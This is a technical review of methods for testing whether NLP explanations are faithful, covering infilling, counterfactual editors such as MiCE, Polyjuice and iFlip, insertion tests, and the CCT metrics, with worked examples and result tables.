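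Infilling worked better when many words were missing. LIME hides about half the words in each of its trial texts. When Pham and colleagues filled those gaps with BERT's first choices, LIME's scores did better under ROAR, where lower retrained accuracy is better. After the top 30 per cent of words were removed, retrained accuracy was 70.82 per cent for LIME with infilling and 77.45 per cent without it. Deleting a single word had lowered their classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 5 points, while LIME's deletions lowered it by 16 to 26, so infilling may help most when deletion reduces accuracy most.

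### Why infilled text lowered accuracy

Hase and colleagues' comparison of five erasure methods seems to contradict this, since infilling often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. They assume that lower accuracy means odder text. If so, infilled text would be the oddest of all, although infilling is designed to produce likely text. Chang and colleagues used a similar measure on photographs, the classifier's confidence in the correct label after random pixels were replaced, and generative infills did best.

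Accuracy can also fall because the infiller changes the evidence. Suppose BERT replaces the last two words of "The film was not good" to give "The film was very popular". The classifier can read the new sentence correctly and still be marked wrong against the original label, as can happen when a tester deletes "not". A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the cause was changed evidence or strange text. When 80 per cent of the tokens are missing, the infiller writes most of the review.

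Pham and colleagues' figures suggest that filling even one gap can change the evidence. On SNLI sentence pairs, replacing a token with BERT's suggestion lowered accuracy by 4.86 points, about the same as deleting it (4.92). If 59 per cent of the replacements restored the original word and so had no effect, accuracy on the other 41 per cent must have fallen by about 12 points. A single new noun can turn a contradiction into an entailment while leaving both sentences natural.

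Hase and colleagues' comparison was also uneven. For the other four methods, they erased ten random sets of tokens from each text and took the classifier's majority answer. For infilling, they used only one set because the method needs so much computation, and it still took close to 48 hours, while the others took up to 12. When 80 per cent of tokens are erased, one version of a text keeps 20 per cent of them, but ten versions together keep about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The majority answers could therefore draw on far more of the original text, which may explain part of the gap.

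The strangeness of the infilled texts probably contributed as well. BERT's pretraining hid only a small part of each text, so the model is likely to write poorly when most of the words are missing. Human labels for the infilled texts would help to show how much each cause contributed. If people agreed with the classifier about the new texts, the infiller had changed the evidence, but if they still chose the original labels, that would suggest that strange text caused the classifier's errors.

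### Language models as their own infillers

Most current language models predict each token only from the tokens before it, so they cannot directly fill a gap in the middle of a text. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) work around this with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of each candidate, given the words before the gap, by the probability that the words after the gap would follow it. They then divide each product by the sum of the products for all candidates to get the infill probabilities.

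Suppose only "slow" and "good" could fill the gap in "The film was ___ but moving". The model gives "slow" a probability of 0.02 and "good" 0.10 after "The film was". It gives "but moving" a probability of 0.01 after "slow" and 0.0005 after "good". The products are 0.0002 and 0.00005, which normalize to infill probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A token's importance is then the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt to its average probability over the infilled prompts.

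The model under test thus supplies its own infills, which removes the influence of a second model. The score can still be near zero for a word that the model relied on, if the context makes that word easy to guess. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts, and found near-zero scores mostly on such predictable tokens. They regard this as normal for a well-trained model.

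Infills to which a model assigns high probability can also be odd. Llama-3.2-1B splits "Passage" into two tokens, and in one prompt it assigned "entence" a higher probability than "age" as the second token, which produces "Passentence".

In most cases the new score beat or came close to five other methods on measures including comprehensiveness and sufficiency. One of the five, ReAgent, also swaps in plausible tokens. But the evidence comes from only seven prompts, and at least one of the tests replaced tokens instead of deleting them, which may have favoured methods based on replacement. The method needs the model's token probabilities and tries every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues suggest keeping only the most likely candidates to reduce the computation.

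A diffusion language model may not need infills, because its training gives the MASK token a meaning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses MASK as the starting point for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a straight path between two embeddings. The paper describes the states on the path from MASK to the actual word as ones the model was trained on. The two ends fit that description, but a point halfway between them corresponds to no token, so the model may never have seen such an input in training.

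## Fluent rewrites as a test of importance scores

An infiller fills a gap with words that are likely in context, so it often restores the original word. Other methods use an editor, a language model that rewrites part of a text to change the classifier's answer while keeping the text natural. In "The film was slow but moving", an editor used to change the answer to "negative" might replace "moving" with "dull". If an explanation identifies the words that matter to the classifier, rewriting only a few of them should flip the answer.

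### MiCE, Polyjuice and iFlip

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) train an editor to learn which words go with which label before it edits any text. They start with T5, a language model that can fill gaps of any length. They mask 20 to 55 per cent of a text's words, choosing those that matter most according to the classifier's gradients, then put the text's label in front and train T5 to restore the missing words.

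To edit a new text, the method puts the classifier's second-choice label in front of it, masks some of the important words and uses T5 to fill the gaps. A binary search looks for a small share of masked words that is enough to flip the classifier's answer. The search tries up to 60 versions of the text in the first round and up to 180 in each of two further rounds, stopping at the first flip.

Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) is a version of the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. It generates variations of a sentence without aiming for a particular label. Users can request one of eight kinds of change, such as negation or deletion, and can use blanks to mark where the change should go. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that Polyjuice writes without reference to the classifier. Users apply the classifier only afterwards,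 to select the variations that change its prediction most.

iFlip, a method from 2026, relies on a general-purpose chat model. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, ask the model to flip a text's label with minimal changes and then run the classifier on the result. If the label has not flipped, they return the text with feedback, up to five times. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words or the chat model's own written critique. With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and written critiques as feedback, iFlip flipped a BERT classifier's answer on 99.6 per cent of film reviews and 90.0 per cent of news articles. On SNLI's sentence pairs it managed only 56.6 per cent when it edited the premise.

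### Validity, minimality and fluency

Researchers usually judge such edits by three measures. Validity is the share of texts whose predicted label changes, also known as the flip rate:

validity = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x̂ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ is an original text, x̂ᵢ is its edited version, and the bracket equals 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise.

Minimality is how little the edit changes the text. Ross and colleagues measure it by counting the fewest word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, then dividing by the length of the original. Changing "moving" to "dull" in the six-word review gives 1/6, or 0.17. Wang and colleagues instead convert each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

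Fluency is how natural the edited text is. Ross and colleagues hide each token in turn, measure how badly T5 predicts it, and divide the average for the edited text by the average for the original. A ratio of 1 means that the two are equally predictable. Wang and colleagues use GPT-2's perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

If GPT-2 gave each of the n tokens a probability of 1/40, the perplexity would be 40. Lower values mean more predictable text.

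MiCE flipped a RoBERTa classifier's answer on all 5,000 film reviews, changing an average of 17.3 per cent of the words, with a fluency ratio of 0.981. When Ross and colleagues trained the editor on randomly masked words instead of important ones, it still flipped every review, and T5 without any such training flipped 99.5 per cent. A search with hundreds of attempts almost always finds a rewrite that works. But these two weaker editors had to change more of the text, 25.7 and 36.0 per cent respectively, so edit size distinguishes the editors better than flip rate does.

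Another weakness of the fluency figures is that the model judging the text is often closely related to the model that edited it. T5 scored text that a fine-tuned T5 had written, and Polyjuice discards a variation if GPT-2 gives it a much lower probability than the original. Neither judge is the classifier under test. Human judges were stricter. Wu and colleagues' crowd workers rated 78 per cent of Polyjuice's film-review sentences and 86 per cent of its SNLI sentences as likely written by native speakers. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some of Polyjuice's outputs still contained markers such as BLANK or EMPTY. The researchers deleted these markers, which can break a sentence in the same way as deleting a word.

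### From edits to a faithfulness test

Ge and colleagues score an explanation by editing the features it selects. They divide validity, the share of edits that flip the model's answer, by the average distance between the original and edited inputs. If editing the words chosen by one method flips 80 per cent of answers at an average distance of 4, the method scores 0.2. A method with the same flip rate at a distance of 2 scores 0.4. Their search tries alternative values for the chosen features and does not require the edited input to read naturally.

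The test in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, adds that requirement. They built three editors from the language models Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B. For each training text, they masked a random 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens, added the correct label and trained the model to write out the full text. To test a method of computing importance scores, they take these steps:

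1. Run the classifier on a text and record its first and second choices of label.
2. Rank the tokens by importance. A token's score is its importance for the first choice minus its importance for the second.
3. Mask the top 10 per cent of tokens.
4. Give an editor the masked text and the second-choice label, and let it write a complete text.
5. Run the classifier on the new text. If the answer has not flipped, mask another 10 per cent and try again, up to 50 per cent.

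The result is the average share of tokens masked, and a lower share counts as higher faithfulness. A text that never flips counts as 50 per cent. If two of four texts flip at 10 and 30 per cent and the other two never flip, the result is (10 + 30 + 50 + 50)/4, or 35 per cent.

### How odd the edited text was

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explained predictions from two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They fine-tuned one version on each dataset and used the other, which Google had already trained to follow instructions, without fine-tuning it.

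They also measured how odd each kind of edit made the text, using negative log-likelihood, which is high when a language model gives low probabilities to a text's tokens. They computed it for 200 original sentences with the Gemma model they were explaining, took the 99th percentile as a threshold, and counted any edited text above it as out-of-distribution. About 1 per cent of the original sentences therefore exceed the threshold too. Using the explained model improves on the fluency measures above, because the test depends on what is unfamiliar to that model.

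The table gives the share of out-of-distribution texts on SST-2, averaged over the five levels of masking. Leave-one-out erasure chose the words.

| Replacement | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| UNK | 1.8 | 97.3 |
| MASK | 0.5 | 93.3 |
| Blocked attention | 0.1 | 62.6 |
| Deletion | 2.3 | 32.8 |
| Editor, GPT-J-6B | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| Editor, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Editor, Pythia-2.8B | 0.9 | 1.3 |

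For the instruction-tuned model, the editors' text was far more ordinary than the text from any other replacement method. The largest of the three editors did worst, producing about ten times as many odd texts as there were among the originals.

After deletion, the share of texts above the threshold also depended heavily on the explanation method used to select the words. Deleting the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest left 81.4 per cent of texts above the threshold, compared with 19.9 per cent for gradient scores. A deletion test on this model would therefore compare the two methods on very different kinds of text. With the Pythia editors, the share stayed below 3 per cent for every method.

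### Why MASK is strange to a decoder

The figures for MASK seem to contradict Hase and colleagues' finding that it was one of the least damaging ways to erase words from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa, but the difference comes from how the models were trained.

BERT is an encoder that represents each position using the words before and after it, and it was pretrained to predict the words replaced by MASK from that context.

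Gemma is a decoder, so each position draws only on earlier words. Its training on ordinary text gave the symbol no such meaning, but the symbol still has an embedding that every later position can draw on.

### Low likelihood and disturbed behaviour

An improbable text does not necessarily disrupt the classifier. Part of the rise in negative log-likelihood comes from the mask symbol itself. Suppose each token in a ten-token review has a negative log-likelihood of 4, and a tester replaces two of them with MASK tokens that score 15 each. The average rises to (8 × 4 + 2 × 15)/10, or 6.2, even if the other eight tokens stay as predictable as before. The classifier might still use those eight tokens as usual.

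Blocking attention also raises the figure by hiding some earlier words from the model, which makes later words harder to predict. Some of the 62.6 per cent may therefore reflect missing information rather than strangeness.

A low out-of-distribution rate does not rule out a confound either. By this measure, only 0.5 per cent of texts edited with MASK were out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned Gemma, fewer than the 1 per cent of unedited sentences that exceed the threshold. Yet reviews with up to half their tokens masked are surely not more ordinary than real ones. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain the low rates by earlier evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to changes in style. This may be true of the probabilities the model assigns to text, but those probabilities may then no longer reflect how unusual a text is. They also do not show whether the model's labels are equally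 insensitive.

Natural text can also trigger a response peculiar to one classifier. In one comparison, iFlip used OLMo 2 7B as the editor and lists of important words as feedback. Its edits changed a BERT classifier's answer on 80.2 per cent of news articles, but the same texts changed a RoBERTa classifier's answer on only 53.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues stopped each search as soon as BERT's answer changed, so many edits may have barely crossed BERT's boundary between labels or relied on one of its quirks.

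The rankings of explanation methods give better evidence that odd text distorts the test. For each text and each kind of replacement, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the methods by how much masking they needed. They computed the rank correlation between the rankings from each pair of replacements, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows how closely each replacement's rankings matched those from the three editors on SST-2.

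| Replacement | Correlation with editors, fine-tuned | Correlation with editors, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Another editor | 0.76 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| UNK | 0.79 to 0.83 | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| MASK | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Blocked attention | 0.74 to 0.79 | 0.55 to 0.57 |
| Deletion | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.54 to 0.56 |

On the fine-tuned model, every replacement gave much the same ranking, so a tester would have gained little from using an editor. On the instruction-tuned model, the editors' rankings still agreed with each other, while the other replacements' rankings agreed less with the editors' and less among themselves (0.43 to 0.67). Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute this to out-of-distribution text. Editors also add evidence, while the other replacements only remove it, but that difference exists for both models, so it can't by itself explain why the rankings diverged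 on only one of them.

However, the measured rates of odd text do not fit this explanation closely. UNK left almost every text above the threshold and deletion left far fewer, but their rankings matched the editors' rankings about equally well. If oddness caused the disagreement, the threshold is a poor measure of the relevant kind of oddness.

Ties also make the methods harder to compare. On the instruction-tuned model, no explanation method let an editor flip the prediction for more than 34.5 per cent of the SST-2 texts. The methods that failed on a text all received 50 per cent and tied for last place, so many of the rankings distinguish only a few methods.

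### Explanations that hardly beat random choice

The table below gives the results on SST-2 with Pythia-1.4B as the editor. "Masked" is the average share of tokens masked, where lower is better, and "flipped" is the share of 200 texts whose answer changed.

| Source of importance scores | Fine-tuned: masked | Fine-tuned: flipped | Instruction-tuned: masked | Instruction-tuned: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
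| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 67.5 | 41.4 | 34.5 |
| Leave-one-out erasure | 35.5 | 56.5 | 40.8 | 29.5 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 32.0 | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 22.0 | 43.6 | 28.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 18.5 | 44.7 | 23.5 |
| Random choice | 44.6 | 22.5 | 44.8 | 21.0 |

On the fine-tuned model, the test clearly separates the gradient scores from random choice. On the instruction-tuned model, the best method needs only four percentage points less masking than random choice, and integrated gradients do about as well as random choice. With 200 texts, a flip rate near 25 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. On AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, random choice did better than every method with both Pythia editors, but not with GPT-J.

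Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that importance scores are less effective on models not fine-tuned for the task. The scores may well be unfaithful, but there are other possible reasons for the result. KernelSHAP and leave-one-out erasure compute their scores by blanking words, so on this model the unnatural inputs may have distorted the scores before the test began. That can't be the whole reason, because the gradient scores also lost most of their lead. Integrated gradients were further limited because the researchers used only five points along the path between the blank input and the text.

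The flip rate also depends on the editor, the model that rewrites the text. With gradient × input scores on IMDb film reviews, Pythia-1.4B flipped the instruction-tuned model's answer on 38.5 per cent of texts and GPT-J on 62.0 per cent. The classifier and the explanations were the same, so Pythia-1.4B often failed where a flip was possible. An unchanged answer may therefore mean that the explanation identified the wrong words or that the editor failed to find the right replacements. Results are comparable only between methods tested with the same editor.

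Even then, flip rate and the amount of masking needed can rank methods differently. With GPT-J on the same reviews, editing randomly chosen words flipped more texts than editing those chosen by leave-one-out erasure (55.5 against 46.0 per cent), but it needed more masking on average (45.8 against 43.8 per cent). If those averages count each failure as 50 per cent masking, the texts that did flip needed about 42 per cent with random words and 37 per cent with erasure. Erasure therefore ranks as more faithful under the rule that fewer edits mean higher faithfulness, even though it flipped fewer texts.

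### When the editor is free to ignore the explanation

A chat model that is free to rewrite any part of a text is poorly suited to testing importance scores. Wang and colleagues varied the list of important words that iFlip gave to OLMo 2 7B, choosing the words either with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, or at random. The table shows the percentage of answers that flipped.

| Words in the feedback | Film reviews | News articles | SNLI, premise edited | SNLI, hypothesis edited |
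|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| Random words | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 |
| Least important words | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.2 | 78.0 |
| Most important words | 96.8 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 76.0 |

Pointing the editor to the most important words worked best only on news articles, where it beat pointing to random words by less than a point. Across four ways of computing importance, it raised the flip rate by about 1 per cent and reduced the amount of editing by 11 per cent compared with pointing to the least important words. The researchers observe that the chat models did not keep to the listed words and often rephrased entire sentences.

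These numbers are weak evidence of whether SHAP's scores were faithful, since the editor could flip the answer without using the words SHAP scored as important. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's protocol is stricter because it masks the chosen words and builds the new text around the rest. This restriction also makes the editor fail more often.

### Shortcuts and new evidence

A classifier may rely on a superficial cue, and an editor that searches for ways to flip its prediction is likely to find that cue. In one of Ross and colleagues' examples, a reviewer praises a film at length and ends with "7/10". MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the classifier then labelled the review negative despite the praise. Across 902 small edits to film reviews, MiCE changed ratings and some other tokens far more often than their frequency would suggest.

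If the classifier relies on ratings, an explanation that ranks "7/10" first deserves credit for revealing this. But suppose an explanation ranks "stylized" first, and the editor replaces that word with "4/10". The answer may flip because the classifier relies on ratings, and the test would then credit the explanation even though "stylized" had no influence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh list shortcut exploitation among the limitations of their method.

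Ordinary words can have the same effect. If "film" is masked in "The film was slow but moving", an editor targeting the "negative" label may well replace it with "flop". A flip in the prediction would show that "flop" is strong evidence of a negative review, but not that "film" was evidence of a positive one. The protocol therefore favors methods that select positions where contrary evidence fits easily. A method that always chose adjectives might score well without using any information about the classifier.

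Editing words at random positions gives some idea of how often new evidence alone is enough to flip a prediction. On the fine-tuned model, these edits flipped the prediction on 22.5 per cent of texts, compared with 67.5 per cent for edits at positions chosen by gradient scores. But random positions include many articles and prepositions, where an editor has little room to insert an opinion. A fairer comparison would use random words of the same grammatical kind as those chosen by gradient scores.

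In an example from Wu and colleagues, a classifier labeled two questions as duplicates, one about helping a friend with serious depression and the other about helping "a friend who is in depression". SHAP gave "friend" in the second question a low score, but when Polyjuice changed that word to "woman", the classifier no longer labeled the questions as duplicates. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that scores computed by masking may not reflect how a model behaves on natural text.

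The low score could still accurately reflect what happens when "friend" is absent. The first question still mentioned a friend, so the new word introduced a difference between the two questions, whereas masking "friend" would only have removed a similarity. Wu and colleagues also chose to show such examples because they clashed with the importance scores, so these cases do not show how common the clash is.

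### What agreement among editors can show

The rankings are consistent across the three editors, which shows that the result does not depend on one editor's choice of words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh count this consistency in the protocol's favour, but the editors are closely related. Pythia and GPT-J were both trained on the Pile, a large collection of text, and the researchers then trained all three editors on the same task in the same format. If all three insert an opinion more easily in place of an adjective than in place of a preposition, their rankings will all favour explanations that select adjectives, and will agree for that reason.

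Agreement with people's edits would be more independent evidence, but it is also hard to interpret. On 76 film reviews, Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with edits people had written to reverse the sentiment. Both sets flipped the classifier's answer and were similar in size, at 17.9 and 14.9 per cent of the words. Yet MiCE changed only about 30 per cent of the words that the people had changed. Several different small edits can evidently flip the classifier's answer on the same review, so the words in one successful edit are not the only ones that matter.

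Testing whether importance scores are valid requires a model whose basis for its predictions is known. Ge and colleagues used a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each feature, and compared the rankings from explanations with the true weights. Their edit-based scores were among those that correlated best with these weights. But a logistic regression over separate words is unaffected by grammar, so this kind of test cannot show whether fluent edits remove the errors that ungrammatical sentences cause in a language model.

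## Inserting words to test free-text explanations

An importance score is assigned to a particular word, so the tester knows which word to edit. A free-text explanation may not single out any word in the input, so testers usually insert a new word instead.

### The insertion test

Atanasova and colleagues designed the test for models that explain their own answers. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original text and record its answer.
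2. Insert a word, or a few consecutive words, and run the model again.
3. If the answer stays the same, try another insertion.
4. If the answer flips, search the new explanation for the inserted words. If it contains none of them, it counts as unfaithful.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral", since not all men are tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", which makes sense because the man's suit is black. But the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which fails the test because it doesn't mention the colour.

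A search for exact words would miss a paraphrase, so one of the researchers read the explanations of 100 texts for each model, 800 in total, and found no paraphrases.

### Random words and a trained editor

Atanasova and colleagues compared two sources of insertions. The first inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, drawing the words from WordNet, a large database of English words. The second is an editor built on T5 and trained, much like MiCE's editor, to fill gaps of one to three tokens in a text, given the text's label. At test time, the editor receives a label other than the model's answer and proposes words to match it. With each source, they tried four candidates at each of four random positions.

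The table gives results for e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with a human-written explanation for each label. The test used a single T5 model to produce both the answer and the explanation.

| Source of insertions | Texts whose answer flipped | Flips with the insertion omitted | All texts with a flip and an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 38.85% | 60.39% | 23.46% |
| Trained editor | 56.70% | 46.12% | 26.15% |

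The last column is the product of the other two: 0.3885 × 0.6039 = 0.2346 for random words and 0.5670 × 0.4612 = 0.2615 for the editor. Random words make the explanations look less faithful when unfaithful cases are counted as a share of flips, but the editor does when they are counted as a share of all texts. The share of all texts depends on how extensively the tester searches, and Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that trying more positions and candidates could raise it.

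Pooling the two sources raised the share of texts with at least one unfaithful explanation to 34.63 per cent. Both sources must therefore have revealed unfaithful explanations for the same 14.98 per cent of texts (23.46 + 26.15 − 34.63), less than half of the pooled share.

The source of insertions can also change which model looks best. Atanasova and colleagues trained four arrangements of T5, including one in which a first model writes the explanation and a second model reads it before answering. This arrangement omitted the insertion least often when the insertions were random words, at 54.26 per cent of flips, less than a point below the next arrangement. When the insertions came from the editor, it omitted them most often, at 52.74 per cent, more than six points above the next arrangement.

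Explanations omitted random words more often than the editor's words in 10 of 12 comparisons across three datasets. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that this is because the random words are rarer in the data. Rarity could have this effect in two ways, and the omission rates don't show which is right. A rare word might change the answer because it makes the text strange, in which case the explanation should not be expected to give the word's meaning as a reason. Or the word's meaning might change the answer, but the model might leave it out because it has learned to write explanations in more ordinary vocabulary. The explanation would then be unfaithful, though the same model might do better with common words.

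### The greyish building

Atanasova and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that insertions rarely have side effects, such as shifting the model's focus to other parts of the text. They argued that even if an insertion did have side effects, the explanation should still mention it.

An example from Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, raises doubts about both points. A text describes an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and the model must decide whether it follows that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8 per cent and explained that he could be sweeping inside a building. After "greyish" was inserted before "building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8 per cent and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.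 Siegel and colleagues call the new explanation unfaithful because it does not mention "greyish".

The word's meaning might have played some part. A writer who mentions a building's colour is probably looking at it from outside, which makes it a little more likely that the man is outside too, but that seems weak evidence for so large a change. Almost any adjective in that position might also have made the model give more weight to the evidence about sweeping. A tester could try "large" or "old" instead, and if those words also flipped the answer, the colour probably wasn't the reason.

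The new sentence also reads naturally. An insertion can therefore raise doubts about content without making the text sound strange, so the assumption that confounding is rare needs testing on natural sentences as well as awkward ones.

The argument that an explanation should mention the insertion anyway is partly right, because someone overseeing the model would want to know that a building's colour can reverse its answer. But suppose the model had written, "The building is greyish, so the man must be outdoors." This explanation would pass the test, but it would give a false reason if any adjective would have had the same effect. The explanation about sweeping might accurately describe the evidence the model used once the insertion had changed its answer.

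The model also explains its new answer in a fresh conversation, without seeing the original text, so it isn't told which word is new. To identify "greyish" as decisive, it would have to know what it would have answered without that word. Requiring this may be reasonable, but it is stricter than asking for the evidence behind an answer.

### Filters for naturalness

Inserting words at random produces many sentences that nobody would write, and later researchers have tried to remove them. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) generated 80 candidate insertions for each text, 20 at each of four positions. They used a chat version of Llama 2 70B to identify the ones that made no sense and kept the top 20 per cent, or 16 per text. They acknowledged that some of these could still be incoherent.

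Siegel and colleagues used the procedure again in 2025, this time with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They read some of the results and found that many sentences in the top 20 per cent were still highly unnatural, so they kept only the top 5 per cent. A percentage cutoff keeps the highest-rated candidates even if all of them are poor. The judge was also one of the models under test, so its ratings may reflect which sentences are unusual for that model, and different sentences may be unusual for the others.

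A language model can also write the insertions. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, asked GPT-4o for 20 versions of each text, each with one added adjective or adverb, and told it to keep the sentences grammatical and natural. They read the insertions for 150 texts and judged them all meaningful and coherent.

Explanations still often omitted these words. Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets, an average of 54.81 per cent of explanations failed after a flip. The rates ranged from 22.44 per cent for Falcon on e-SNLI to 72.91 per cent for Llama on ComVE, a task in which the model picks the sentence that violates common sense. Many explanations evidently fail even without badly written insertions. But the result does not measure the effect of naturalness alone, because GPT-4o may tend to choose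 adjectives that suit the sentence rather than a random sample of those that read naturally.

Cheah and colleagues used rejection sampling in their work on training models to explain themselves. They generated several insertions for each text, asked a language model whether each edited sentence still sounded natural, and kept the insertions with the highest probability of "Yes".

Odd sentences survived this filter too. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions and "cut to the chase", and the model must choose what Remy will want to do next. Qwen3-8B originally chose "give directions in an organized fashion". The insertion changed this option to "give directions in an tutorially organized fashion", and the model switched to the option of making sure that the directions were accurate. Its explanation didn't mention "tutorially", so the test counted it as unfaithful. But the model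 may have rejected the edited option because it no longer made sense, rather than because of what the inserted word meant.

Some researchers still insert random words without a naturalness filter. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) presents a method for explaining why a model is unsure about a factual claim. To test the explanations, it draws three random adjectives or adverbs from WordNet for each of four positions in a text. That gives 12 edits per text, or 7,200 for 600 texts, and the analysis uses them all, so none were filtered out. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), submitted in July, includes this work and describes the same procedure, also without a filter.

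### From omissions to correlations

The insertion test has a flaw that no filter can fix. Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model can pass every time by copying the whole input into its explanation. The copy always contains the inserted word but doesn't show which words mattered.

Their alternative, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), measures whether explanations mention influential insertions more often than uninfluential ones. It uses every insertion, including those that leave the answer unchanged, and measures influence by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after the edit:

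TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x on the original and edited texts. For "greyish", the probability of "entailment" rose by 0.936 and that of "neutral" fell by 0.937, so the distance is about 0.94. By this measure, a rise from 1 to 49 per cent is also a large effect, even if the top answer stays the same, and a rise from 49 to 51 per cent is a small one.

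The score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word:

CCT = (mean TVD if mentioned − mean TVD if omitted) / (standard deviation of TVD) × √(share mentioned × share omitted)

Suppose explanations mention 40 per cent of insertions, and the average distance is 0.30 for the mentioned insertions and 0.10 for the rest, with an overall standard deviation of 0.25. The score is then 0.20/0.25 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.39. A score of 0 would mean that mentions were unrelated to influence, as they are when a model copies its input.

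The two tests gave very different verdicts on Llama 2 70B when it answered first and then explained:

| Dataset | Unfaithful under the insertion test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA (common-sense questions with five options) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

Explanations on ECQA look the most faithful under the insertion test and the least faithful under the CCT. They tend to repeat large parts of the question, so they mention most insertions, whether or not those affected the model's prediction.

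This also complicates Wang and Atanasova's main result. They gave each model a list of the five input words that mattered most to its answer and had it revise its explanation. When the words were selected using the model's attention, the share of unfaithful explanations fell from 54.81 to 36.02 per cent after three rounds. The explanations also became longer, though length alone does not account for the improvement, because written critiques produced even longer explanations with a smaller gain. But Wang and Atanasova counted omissions only after flips, so their score does not show whether the revised explanations also mentioned more words that made no difference.

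The CCT needs the model's answer probabilities, which companies do not always provide. In their 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues therefore introduced the phi-CCT, which replaces the distance with a yes-or-no record of whether the answer flipped and measures the correlation between flips and mentions. Across their experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the CCT, while scores from the original insertion test accounted for 9 per cent.

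### How the mix of edits enters the score

A phi-CCT score depends on how often insertions flip the answer as well as on how the explanations behave. To show this, Siegel and colleagues treat an explanation as a detector of flips. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of flipping insertions that it mentions. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other insertions that it mentions. If k is the number of flips divided by the number of non-flips, then:

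phi-CCT = √k (TPR − FPR) / √[(TPR·k + FPR) × ((1 − TPR)·k + (1 − FPR))]

Suppose a model's explanations have a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3. On ComVE, 1.4 per cent of insertions flipped Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answer, so k is 0.014/0.986, or about 0.0142. The formula gives 0.119 × 0.3 / √(0.309 × 0.706), which is about 0.08. If half of the insertions had flipped the answer, k would be 1 and the score would be 0.3/√(0.9 × 1.1), or about 0.30. In both cases, the explanations mention 60 per cent of the insertions that flipped the answer and 30 per cent of those that didn't.

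The flip rate can even reverse a comparison. The table adds an invented set of terser explanations, which mention fewer insertions of either kind.

| Explanations | TPR | FPR | Score if 1.4% flip | Score if 50% flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Terse | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

When few inserted words change a model's answer, mentioning too many of the words that don't change it lowers the model's score more than missing a few that do. Siegel and colleagues found that instructions to be concise raised Qwen's scores for this reason.

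Scores based only on flips have a different weakness. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the tests to models that process images. One of its scores is 1 minus the share of all examples in which the answer flipped and the explanation omitted the edit. If only 1.4 per cent of edits cause flips, this score cannot fall below 0.986, even if every explanation of a flip omits the edit. The paper therefore also reports the share of flips whose explanations mention the edit.

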